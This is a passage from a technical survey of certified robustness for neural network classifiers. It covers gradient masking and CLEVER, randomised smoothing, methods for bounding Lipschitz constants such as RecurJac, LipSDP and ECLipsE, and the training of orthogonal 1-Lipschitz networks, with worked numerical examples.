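This advantage disappears if the gradients give no useful direction, a problem called gradient masking. It can arise when the gradients are close to zero, too noisy or misleading, whether or not the network's designer intended it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree. It also explains that masking is a poor defence because it exploits weaknesses in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

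Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that gradient masking can mislead CLEVER as well as attacks. If every input to a very sensitive network is first rounded to the nearest of 255 levels per unit, the network computes almost the same function, but its output is constant between jumps. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the CLEVER score takes its highest possible value, R.

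CLEVER's theory requires a Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps does not have, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction s of each step, their slope is 1/s, which is finite, and samples still miss them when s is small enough. For a CIFAR-10 image and 512,000 samples, s = 10⁻¹² leaves a chance of less than 0.2% that any input value of any sample lands on a ramp. In a proved bound, however, the ramps multiply the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants by 10¹², so the certificate shrinks almost to zero.

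Goodfellow also pointed out that ordinary rounding can have the same effect, for instance when a unit's slope is so small that the computer records it as zero. A user who gets a high score then has no warning that it is wrong, which illustrates the paper's objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they had designed the score for evaluators with full access to the network, who can see a rounding step and allow for it when computing gradients. They did this for an ImageNet network with two kinds of masking, coarser colour values and JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without masking, and 0.102 and 0.115 with it, so masking did not inflate the score.

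This works well for masking that the evaluator knows about. It doesn't help with unnoticed numerical errors, and the corrected score is still an estimate.

The reply also introduced a second-order score for networks with smooth activation functions. Let γ be the gap between the two class scores at x, b the length of the gap's gradient there, and a the largest spectral norm of its matrix of second derivatives in the ball. The prediction is then safe from class j up to

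(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a,

as long as this does not exceed R. With a proved value of a, this is a true certificate based on the gradient at a single point. But Weng and colleagues estimate a by sampling too. The ReLU in the running example shows the danger. Its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and as a approaches zero the formula approaches γ/b = 5/2.24 = 2.24, the same false guarantee that the gradient at x gave on its own.

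### The record of tested defences

Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in research on defences without guarantees, such as input transformations and detectors of unusual inputs. Researchers show that a defence works against known attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it. In one re-evaluation, which Weng and colleagues cite, a single attack method bypassed ten detection methods. The original measurements remain valid because they were only upper limits on robustness, but the later attacks show that those limits were far too high.

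Adversarial training has held up better, but it relies on attacks during training as well as in testing. It tries to minimise the worst loss within a ball around each training input. Brau and colleagues note that an attack may not find this worst loss, so training minimises a smaller value instead. Training with weak single-step attacks can even mask the network's gradients. According to an explanation cited in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, such training has a degenerate solution in which a linear approximation no longer describes the loss reliably, so the single-step attack fails even though the network has not become robust.

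### What tests are good for

Tests have advantages over proofs. An attack needs no special architecture and can run on networks far too large for exact verification. CLEVER also scales to ImageNet networks. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, so even a modest attack can show that a weak network is not robust.

Tests also show how much a certificate could improve. If an attack succeeds only slightly beyond the certified radius, no better proof can raise the radius by much. A large gap means the attack, the proof or both are weak. Weng and colleagues similarly suggest that when known attacks need much larger changes than the CLEVER score, a more effective attack may exist.

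Tests can also catch mistakes in proofs and programs, as they did with the MNIST certificates. Luo and colleagues checked their proofs of the Lipschitz constants of common activation functions by searching numerically for each function's steepest point. Earlier papers had given a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, but the exact value is 1/4. The search supports that value, and the proof rules out a steeper point that the search might have missed.

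### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces certificates from random samples, so it appears to be an exception to the limits of sampling described above. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from any existing classifier. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of x and returns the class that the original classifier is most likely to choose for the noisy input.

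Let p be the probability that the original classifier assigns the noisy input to class A. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier returns A at x and at every input closer than

σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, p = 0.84 gives a radius of about σ, and p = 0.977 gives about 2σ. The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, which may have arbitrarily steep regions or jumps.

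The guarantee rests on a proved gradient bound for p as a function of x. Let h be 1 wherever the original classifier chooses A and 0 elsewhere, so that p(x) is the average of h(x + ε) over the noise ε. Moving x shifts the bell curve of the noise and leaves h alone, so we can differentiate the bell curve instead of h. In the direction of a vector v of length 1, p changes at the rate

average of h(x + ε) · (v·ε)/σ².

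This rate is bounded because v·ε is a normal variable with standard deviation σ and h lies between 0 and 1. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) replaces h with 1 and v·ε with its absolute value, which gives an upper bound of √(2/π)/σ, about 0.80/σ. We can halve this bound to about 0.40/σ, because the rate is greatest when h is 1 where v·ε is positive and 0 elsewhere.

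The value of p narrows the possibilities further. Among all functions h with average p, the one that changes fastest in direction v is 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v and 0 on the other. This gives

‖∇p‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) states this bound for σ = 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of Φ⁻¹(p) is ∇p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so its length is at most 1/σ at every input. (The 2023 paper on text classification prints σ here instead of 1/σ.) For class A to lose its majority, Φ⁻¹(p) must fall to Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, which takes a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p). The certificate is again a margin divided by a proved limit on the gradient.

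Cohen and colleagues reached the same radius by finding the worst original classifier for a given p, which again has a flat boundary. Because that classifier exists, p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Knowing more about the classifier can tighten the gradient bound. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) considers classifiers whose scores never exceed some r below 1. With r = 0.8 and an averaged score of 0.6, its formula lowers the gradient bound at that point from 1/σ to about 0.66/σ.

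Sampling serves only to estimate p, which the theorem converts into a radius. The estimate is reliable for any classifier because p is an average of zeros and ones. A region that the noise reaches with probability 10⁻¹⁹² can change p by at most 10⁻¹⁹², but it can change the largest gradient in a ball by any amount.

In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the most likely class and another 100,000 to estimate that class's probability, p. From the larger sample they computed a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence, and used that limit in the formula. The chance of issuing a false certificate for a given image is therefore at most 0.1%. If the lower limit is not above 1/2, the procedure gives no certificate.

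In the running example with σ = 0.1, the boundary near x is almost exactly a straight line 0.099 away. The original classifier therefore assigns noisy inputs to the negative class with probability p = Φ(0.99), about 0.839, and the certified radius is 0.1 · 0.99 = 0.099. Estimating p from 100,000 samples would typically reduce the radius to about 0.0975, and using only 100 samples would reduce it to about 0.05. Adding 3,070 inputs that the classifier ignores would not change these figures.

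Taking more samples raises the radius only slowly. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. Certifying larger radii therefore usually requires more noise, which makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, where each certificate took 110 seconds, the best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3, using noise levels σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Accuracy with no required radius fell from 67% to 57% and then 44% as the noise increased.

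The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original may be as easy to attack as before. In use, the smoothed classifier must estimate its prediction from a vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues let it abstain when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the vote nearly even and force it to abstain much more often, without changing the class that is truly most likely.

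## Computing gradient bounds for a trained network

Randomised smoothing gives no guarantee for the original network. To certify that network, we need a proven upper bound on the norm of its gradient throughout a ball. The gradient of a ReLU network depends only on which units are on, so it takes finitely many values. In principle, we could list these values and take the largest norm. But n units that may switch have up to 2^n on-off patterns, which is more than 10¹⁸ for 60 units.

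No known shortcut works for every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network withstands every input change of a given size is NP-complete. In 2018 Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for either problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have none known. Luo and colleagues cite a result by Jordan and Dimakis that also rules out fast, good approximations, assuming that certain logic problems take exponential time.

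Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, cite a hard case with a single layer of ReLU units, where the task is to find the largest possible sum of the gradient's absolute entries. If every on-off pattern can occur, this is the maximum of

Σ_r Σ_k t_k s_r v_r W_rk,

where W holds the first layer's weights and v the output weights, each s_r is 0 or 1 (unit r off or on), and each t_k is +1 or −1 (the sign of entry k). Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang showed that this is equivalent to Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network of points into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight.

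These results describe the worst case, and exact methods still work on small networks. LipMIP uses an integer-programming solver to handle the on-off choices and compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network for some distance measures, but not for Euclidean distance. For larger networks we have to accept an upper bound. A bound that is too high gives a certified radius that is smaller than necessary but still valid, whereas an estimate such as CLEVER can give a radius that is too large.

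### The product of the layers' norms

The bound that takes the least compute is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which requires only the weight matrices. Szegedy and colleagues used it in their paper on adversarial examples.

Programs usually estimate each norm by power iteration. They start with a random vector, multiply it repeatedly by W and Wᵀ, rescale it to length 1, and measure how much W stretches the result. This estimate approaches the norm from below, since W stretches no vector of length 1 by more than ‖W‖₂, although Luo and colleagues describe it as an upper estimate. A certificate therefore has to allow for the remaining error.

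The product is loose because it treats each layer's most stretched output as pointing exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Virmaux and Scaman calculated the overlap for two independent random directions. In many dimensions such directions are almost perpendicular, but a ReLU layer can switch off the units that reduce the overlap, leaving an overlap of 1/π, about 0.32. If each matrix stretched one direction far more than all others, the product would be too large by a factor of about π per ReLU layer, or roughly three billion for a network with 20 weight matrices. This is only a guide, because real layers are not independent.

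Their method SeqLip uses the actual overlaps between neighbouring layers, but it has to search over the units' slopes. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested it in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* on a network with five layers of 20 units, and it did not finish within ten minutes.

### Which units can switch

A local bound can be much smaller because most units may be unable to switch within a small ball. This is easy to check for the first layer, where a step of length R changes z_r by at most R times the length of row r of W_1. In the running example, the rows have lengths 1, 2 and 1, so at x = (3, 4) with R = 0.05, z₁ stays between 2.95 and 3.05, z₂ between 7.9 and 8.1, and z₃ between −0.1 and 0. The first two units stay on and the third stays off, so the gradient is (1, −2) throughout the ball, with length 2.24.

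Weng and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Fast-Lip, published separately from CLEVER in 2018. For a network with one layer of ReLU units, it works as follows:

1. Find lower and upper limits for every unit's z over the ball.
2. Sort the units into those that are always on, always off, or uncertain.
3. For each entry k of the gradient, add up the contributions (W_2)_r(W_1)_rk of the units that are always on. Adding the positive contributions of the uncertain units gives an upper limit for the entry, and adding their negative contributions instead gives a lower limit.
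4. Take the larger absolute value of each entry's two limits, and compute the length of the resulting vector.

(The formula that Luo and colleagues give for the uncertain units prints the second layer's weights in both places.)

With R = 0.1, z₃ lies between −0.15 and 0.05, so the third unit is uncertain. The first entry of the gradient gets 1 from the first unit and either 0 or 100 from the third, so it lies between 1 and 101. The second entry is −2. The bound is therefore the length of (101, −2), about 101.02, and it is exact.

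The bound can exceed the largest gradient length, because the entries may reach their limits under different on-off patterns. Suppose two uncertain units contribute (1, 1) and (1, −1) to the gradient. The first entry can be as large as 2 and the second as large as 1, so the bound is √5, about 2.24. But the first entry reaches 2 only when both units are on, and the second entry is then 0, so the longest gradient is (2, 0), of length 2.

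### Combining several radii

Treating the first 0.05 of the path separately raised the running example's certificate from 0.05 to about 0.098. The same idea works with any number of balls. Let L_i be an upper bound on the gradient's length within distance R_i of x, for increasing radii R_1, R_2, …, with R_0 = 0. On a straight line from x, the stretch between distances R_(i−1) and R_i lies inside the ball of radius R_i, so the output changes by at most L_i(R_i − R_(i−1)) over that stretch. The prediction is safe as long as these bounds add up to less than the gap between the scores.

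In the example, the calculation over the two stretches certifies a distance of 0.0984, and the true distance is 0.0990. The gap remains because the calculation lets the input move along (1, −2) in the first stretch and along (101, −2) in the second, while a straight line has only one direction.

Zhang and colleagues state their certificate for a single radius, but we can also use their gradient bounds to add up stretches in this way. Each extra radius requires one more run of the bounding method.

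Verifiers often bound the output directly instead of the gradient. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, max(0, z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval. Han and Kim use this line together with a line cz below the ReLU, where c is between 0 and 1. Replacing every uncertain unit by such lines leaves a linear function, whose maximum over a ball of radius R is its value at the centre plus R times the length of its gradient. At R = 0.0989, the upper line for the third unit has a slope of about 0.25, and the resulting limit on f is just below zero, which certifies 0.0989, slightly more than the two stretches did. Repeating the replacement through the layers of a deep network gives limits on z for its units, and the gradient bounds below start from these limits.

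### Bounding the Jacobian of a deeper network

The derivative of the output with respect to an early layer depends on the slopes of all later units, so it too is known only to lie in an interval. Treating these intervals as independent makes the bound grow quickly with depth. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fast-Lip gives useful certificates only for networks with fewer than four layers.

RecurJac, their own method, removes part of this uncertainty before it accumulates. Suppose an input feeds two uncertain units, both with weight 1, and the output's derivatives with respect to those units' outputs are 3 − 2s and 1 + 2s, where s is the unknown slope of a later unit. The derivative with respect to the input is

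p(3 − 2s) + q(1 + 2s),

where p and q are the two units' own slopes, and p, q and s all lie between 0 and 1. Each bracket lies between 1 and 3, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 6. But both brackets are positive whatever s is, so the sum is largest when p = q = 1. It then equals 4, because the two terms in s cancel.

RecurJac does this systematically, starting from the output. Where it can prove the sign of a derivative, it fixes the preceding unit's slope at the value that makes the result largest. The weight matrices on either side of a fixedslope then multiply into one, which leaves the same kind of problem for a network with one layer fewer, and RecurJac repeats the procedure on that network. Where the sign is unknown, it uses intervals instead. Each bound it returns is valid because it never excludes a slope that could give a larger value.

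The recursion multiplies the computation needed for Fast-Lip by at most the number of layers. It also works for sigmoid, tanh and other activation functions whose slopes are bounded and never negative. Zhang and colleagues report local Lipschitz bounds up to a hundred times smaller than those from the best non-recursive method. Starting the recursion from the input instead of the output usually gives slightly tighter bounds, but it takes one run per input instead of one per output, which is far more work for an image classifier.

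Bounds on individual entries of the gradient can also rule out stationary points. If the bounds show that one entry keeps the same sign throughout a ball, the gradient is never zero there, so the ball contains no minimum, maximum or other stationary point. For the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the radius within which they could prove this shrank steadily as the networks became deeper.

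Shi and colleagues extended the line-based approach to the backward pass in 2022. Backpropagation multiplies a derivative y by a unit's slope s. If y lies between l < 0 and u > 0 and s lies between 0 and 1, intervals tell us only that sy is between l and u. Straight lines give

l(u − y)/(u − l) ≤ sy ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

For l = −1, u = 1 and y = 0, the upper line gives 0.5 instead of 1. The lines also keep the dependence on y, so when we write y in terms of later layers, terms can cancel as they did in the example with p and q. Where we know the sign of y, we don't need a chord, and the step is the same as RecurJac's.

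Shi and colleagues combined this with branch and bound, which splits an uncertain unit into two cases, on and off, bounds the gradient in each, and keeps the larger bound. A split never loosens the bound, but k splits can produce 2^k cases. Han and Kim describe the results as nearly as tight as those of integer programming, on networks too large for integer programming to handle. The method measures an input change by its largest absolute entry, so it measures the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries.

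### Semidefinite programming

Methods that bound the Jacobian entry by entry lose accuracy when they combine the entries into a Euclidean length. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, works with Euclidean lengths from the start and doesn't use derivatives. It compares two arbitrary inputs and writes Δ for the difference between the values they produce. The change Δh in a ReLU unit's output always lies between 0 and the change Δz in what it receives, so

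Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

For a network with one layer of units, suppose we can find a number L and a multiplier λ_r ≥ 0 for each unit such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W_2Δh‖² ≥ Σ_r λ_r Δh_r(Δz_r − Δh_r)

for all vectors Δx and Δh, where Δz = W_1Δx. For changes that the network can actually produce, the right-hand side is at least zero. The output therefore changes by at most L‖Δx‖, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the entire input space.

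Both sides of the condition are quadratic, so the condition holds exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising L² under such a condition is a semidefinite programme, which standard solvers can handle. In the running example, the best multipliers are about 202, 5,102 and 20,208, and the bound is 101.02, which is exactly the true constant. Using a single multiplier for the whole layer makes the programme smaller but raises the bound to 123.5.

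The matrix has a row for every input and every unit, so the semidefinite programme takes a long time to solve for a deep network. Semidefinite programmes can be solved in polynomial time, so the running time grows polynomially with depth, although Xu and Sivaranjani say the growth is exponential. In their own measurements on networks 60 units wide, going from 10 to 20 layers raised the running time from 28 to 211 seconds, which is close to cubic growth. Even cubic growth makes the programme too slow for networks with many layers.

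### Solving one layer at a time

The large matrix has a helpful structure, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xu and Sivaranjani used this in 2024 to split the programme into a sequence of small ones, a method they call ECLipsE. At each layer, it computes a matrix M_l such that

Δh_lᵀ M_l Δh_l ≤ ‖Δx‖².

This confines the changes in h_l to an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where the layers up to that point stretch the input and short in the others. The product of spectral norms confines them only to a sphere, so it loses this information about direction at every layer.

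The first matrix is the identity, M_0 = I. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers for layer l. The inequality for the units gives ΔhᵀΛΔh ≤ ΔhᵀΛW_lΔh_(l−1), and completing the square leads to

M_l = Λ − ¼ Λ W_l M_(l−1)⁻¹ W_lᵀ Λ.

After the last layer of units, the bound is the square root of ‖W_L M_(L−1)⁻¹ W_Lᵀ‖₂.

The split is exact for any fixed multipliers, but choosing them in order can loosen the bound, because each small programme optimises them for the next weight matrix and later layers may need different ones. In return, the running time grows only in proportion to depth. The running example has a single layer of units, so there are no later layers to consider, and ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP, 101.02.

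A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and sets it by a formula, 2/‖W_l M_(l−1)⁻¹ W_lᵀ‖₂, without solving any programme. Xu and Sivaranjani call this choice optimal. It does make the smallest eigenvalue of M_l as large as possible, but this need not give the smallest Lipschitz bound. In the example the formula sets the multiplier to 0.5 and the bound is 153.0, while the best single multiplier gives 123.5. The bounds on the example's gradient over the whole input space are then:

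| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 200.02 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 153.0 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 123.5 |
| LipSDP or ECLipsE, one multiplier per unit | 101.02 |
| True value | 101.02 |

ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the 2025 method, adds information about a ball around x. Before choosing the multipliers for layer l, it uses M_(l−1) to bound how far each unit's z can move within the ball. This limits the unit's range of slopes, and a narrower range allows a smaller bound. In the running example, the method finds that no unit can switch at any radius below 0.05, so it multiplies the two layers into the single matrix (1, −2), which gives a bound of 2.24.

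The guarantee depends on these slope ranges being correct. For tanh, Xu and Sivaranjani's printed formula takes the slope at the endpoint nearer zero as the maximum. This is too low when the interval contains zero, where the slope is 1; Zhang and colleagues treat that case correctly. Because solvers work with finite precision, they can return multipliers that narrowly violate the matrix condition. The program therefore checks the condition after each step and falls back on a simpler version if the condition fails.

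### Measured bounds and running times

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on ReLU networks with random weights, five inputs and two outputs. They ran nearly all of the methods on a laptop. The local method bounded the gradient within a ball of radius 1, and the others bounded it everywhere. These are the results for networks 40 units wide.

| Method | Bound, 5 layers | Bound, 25 layers | Time, 25 layers |
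|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 24.3 | 24,404 | not given |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 8.69 | 75.1 | 0.035 s |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 5.54 | 9.57 | 59 s |
| ECLipsE | 4.94 | 8.98 | 29 s |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 3.77 | 2.11 | 98 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate version | 4.57 | 1.32 | 44 s |

For the 25-layer network, the product of norms is too large by a factor of at least 11,500, equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 per layer. ECLipsE-Fast removes most of this excess in a fraction of a second.

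The paper describes its most accurate local version as equal to or better than LipSDP with one multiplier per unit, but its full results are more mixed. Across 20 combinations of depth and width, the local bound was looser than LipSDP's in 11, even though it had to hold only in a small ball. In those cases, choosing the multipliers in sequence loosened the bound more than local information tightened it. A global bound also holds in every ball, so when both bounds can be computed, the smaller is the better one to use.

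On deeper networks, LipSDP did not finish within an hour unless the researchers split the network into blocks of ten layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds. For a network with 70 layers of 120 units, the product of spectral norms was 8 · 10¹⁴. The block version of LipSDP lowered this bound to 32,328 in 27 minutes on three processors, and ECLipsE-Gen-Local lowered it to 4,764 in 24 minutes on one processor. Even 4,764 is too large for a useful certificate, since a margin of 10 would give a radius of only 0.0015.

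The size of the ball can matter more than the choice of method. For a network with 30 layers of 128 units, the gradient at the centre of the ball had a norm of 0.00154. These are the bounds from the most accurate local version:

| Radius | Bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,804,000 |
| 1 | 938,200 |
| 1/5 | 84,710 |
| 1/25 | 0.00903 |
| 1/125 | 0.00211 |
| 1/3,125 | 0.00154 |

As the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25, the bound falls by a factor of more than nine million. When the ball is small enough that no unit in a layer can switch, the method multiplies that layer exactly into the next one. This also narrows the ranges for later units, so more layers become exact. At the smallest radius the bound equals the gradient norm at the centre, which no valid bound can be below. The network is then practically linear in the ball, so the derivative at one point also describes its surroundings. The formula-based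 version still gives a bound of about 600,000 at the smallest radius, because it allows slopes down to zero even for units that are provably on.

### Trained networks

Random networks with five inputs are a poor guide to image classifiers, so Xu and Sivaranjani also trained two networks on MNIST, one normally and one with the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues. Each had three layers of 128 units and about 134,000 weights, and reached at least 98% accuracy. Both used ELU, an activation function similar to ReLU but curved for negative inputs.

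Gradient bounds were computed around 20 sampled images for eight radii between 1/256 and 1/2. The network trained with the penalty had a smaller average bound at every radius, and attacks of the same size succeeded against it less often. The penalty acts only on the Jacobian at the training images, so it could have left large gradients between them. The bounds show that, in this network, it also reduced the gradient throughout balls around other images.

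For the penalised network, the product of spectral norms is 236.4. The local bounds gave certified radii on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product. With a margin of 10, the product certifies a radius of 0.030, and 6.14 times that is 0.18. Each of the eight bounds gave a candidate radius for an image. Adding up the stretches would use all eight bounds without computing a new one. The resulting certified radius could not be smaller than the best single one, because a bound for a large ball also holds in every smaller ball.

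Han and Kim worked with much larger networks, including ConvHuge with its 17 million parameters, but they changed the networks to make them easier to bound. They took adversarially trained networks, replaced selected ReLU units with linear functions, and then trained further. A linear unit has one known slope, so it adds no uncertainty. They chose units whose z varied over a wide interval and fed into large weights, because these loosen the next layer's bounds most.

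They report that this lowers the local Lipschitz constant to about the level of networks trained for certification. The replacement can raise the true constant even when the new slope is at most 1, although they state that it cannot. For example, two identical uncertain units with output weights 1 and −1 cancel exactly, so the output is constant. Replacing one with a linear function of slope 0.5 breaks the cancellation and gives the output a slope of 0.5 or −0.5. Their argument is better suited to computed bounds, which often don't account for such cancellations and already allow for every slope between 0 and 1.

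Without changes of this kind, large networks remain very hard to certify. According to Han and Kim, even verifiers that use branch and bound become impractical on larger networks, which have too many uncertain units to split. Weng and colleagues did compute Fast-Lip certificates in 2018 for ordinary ReLU networks with millions of parameters, including CIFAR-10 networks with layers of up to 2,048 units. But Fast-Lip's bounds loosen quickly with depth, so a large network's certificate can be too small to be useful.

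## Networks built to have a known gradient bound

Instead of bounding the gradient of a finished network, as the methods in the previous section do, we can constrain every layer during training so that its spectral norm is at most 1. If the activation function never increases distances, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' norms, and therefore at most 1. Researchers call such a network 1-Lipschitz. Its certificate is the margin divided by √2, which requires evaluating the network only once.

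Scaling the layers down after training does not enlarge the certificate, so the constraint helps only if the network is trained under it. In the running example, we can divide W_1 and its biases by 2 and W_2 by 100.01, which gives both layers a spectral norm of 1. But the output at x = (3, 4) shrinks from −5 to −0.025, so the certificate is 0.025, the same as the product of norms gave.

### Why the weight matrices should be orthogonal

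A matrix with spectral norm 1 can still shrink vectors in most directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 1, but together they shrink every vector tenfold. The product of the norms therefore overestimates the gradient bound by a factor of ten, which makes the certificate ten times too small.

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. All its singular values are then 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. A product of any number of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal and has norm exactly 1, so the product bound is exact. A matrix with fewer rows than columns can't preserve the length of every vector. Luo and colleagues show that, at best, it preserves lengths in some directions and maps the rest to zero.

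ReLU brings some of the slack back because it discards negative values. The function |x| never changes faster than x does, but it is usually built from ReLUs as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The two weight matrices in this construction each have norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2. Sorting avoids this problem. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, and the activation function puts the larger value first. The last layer then subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x| with two matrices of norm 1. Activation functions that sort their inputs in small groups are common in 1-Lipschitz networks because they only rearrange values, which preserves the length of the vector.

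A skip connection can make ReLU suitable too. One design replaces the usual layer with

x − (2/‖W‖₂²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

The layer's Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖₂²)WᵀDW, where D is the diagonal matrix of the units' slopes. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖₂², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With a single weight of 1 and no bias, it computes −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks of such layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region. Whether they can do the same for functions with several outputs is an open question.

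### Penalising departures from orthogonality

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty for each weight matrix to the training loss:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F².

With β = 1/2 and a learning rate of 1/2, one step of gradient descent on this penalty alone changes every singular value s of W to s(3 − s²)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that this is the first-order version of Björck and Bowie's older algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix.

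During training, the steps that reduce the classification loss keep moving W away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrective steps in between, so the constraint holds only approximately. If 20 layers each have a norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is 2.65, and a program that assumes a constant of 1 would issue certificates 2.65 times too large. The certificates are sound only if the program uses upper bounds on the actual norms.

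### Computing orthogonal matrices from free parameters

A second approach makes the constraint exact by training a free matrix θ and computing the weight matrix from it. The Cayley transform starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A, and sets

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

This W is orthogonal for every θ. For example, if θ has the rows (3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1), then A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees. Ordinary gradient descent can change θ freely, and W remains a rotation.

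The Cayley transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix that reverses some direction, such as a rotation by 180 degrees, although it can come arbitrarily close to that rotation. The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, is also orthogonal, because its transpose, exp(−A), is its inverse. It can produce every rotation, including by 180 degrees, but neither method can produce reflections. Both methods require computing the transformation and differentiating through it at every training step. After training, a program can store W and use it like any other weight matrix.

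Convolutions are harder because the large matrix that represents a convolution has to be orthogonal as a whole. If the window wraps around at the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits the image into wave patterns of different frequencies, and the convolution acts on each frequency separately. With c channels, meaning c numbers per pixel, the convolution multiplies the c values at each frequency by a c × c matrix. The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths, so the convolution is orthogonal when each of these small matrices is. We can therefore apply the complex version of the Cayley transform at each frequency.

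The resulting filters usually extend over the whole image, which makes them too slow to apply directly. Programs instead do the calculation in the frequency domain, which requires one Fourier transform and one inverse transform per layer, even after training. The exponential can be computed with convolutions instead of Fourier transforms, but this requires summing the terms of its series again for every input.

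### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

The third approach trains W itself but changes the optimiser so that every step leads from one orthogonal matrix to another. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. An ordinary step, W − αG, generally destroys orthogonality. The constrained step is

W exp(−αS), with S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW).

Since Sᵀ = −S, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. For example, suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity, G has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and α = 0.1. The ordinary step gives a matrix that stretches one direction by 0.5% and shrinks another by 9.5%. The constrained step uses only the rotational part of G and turns W by 0.1 radians.

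Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this method to train 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Computing an exact exponential at every step would take too long, but the steps in large networks are small, so the first few terms of the series are nearly enough. When the Frobenius norm of the exponent is below 0.05, the optimiser stops at the squared term. For a 2 × 2 rotation, this approximation stretches vectors by less than two parts in ten million. The stretching could still reach 0.2% over ten thousand such steps, so the optimiser replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

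LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution with one channel preserves all lengths only if its window has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image. (The theorem holds only if the window is small compared with the image. On a row of four pixels that wraps around, the weights ½, ½, ½ and −½ also preserve lengths.) Each LipNeXt block therefore rotates the channels at every position, shifts some of them by one position in each direction, rotates them back, and applies another orthogonal matrix. The activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. With suitable rotations before and after it, this function can also sort pairs of values.

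Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in a 16-bit number format to save time. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Rounding also makes the network's output move in small jumps when it runs, so the network has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate bound, valid over the whole ball, on how far rounding can move the outputs. Murray tested the certifier on dense networks, which are much simpler than LipNeXt.

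### Training for larger margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can have correct certificates that are all close to zero. To certify a radius ε, its margin must exceed √2 · ε, which is 0.2 for the common test radius of 36/255. The simplest loss that asks for this is the hinge loss,

max(0, √2 · ε − M),

where M is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It is zero once the example has the required certificate.

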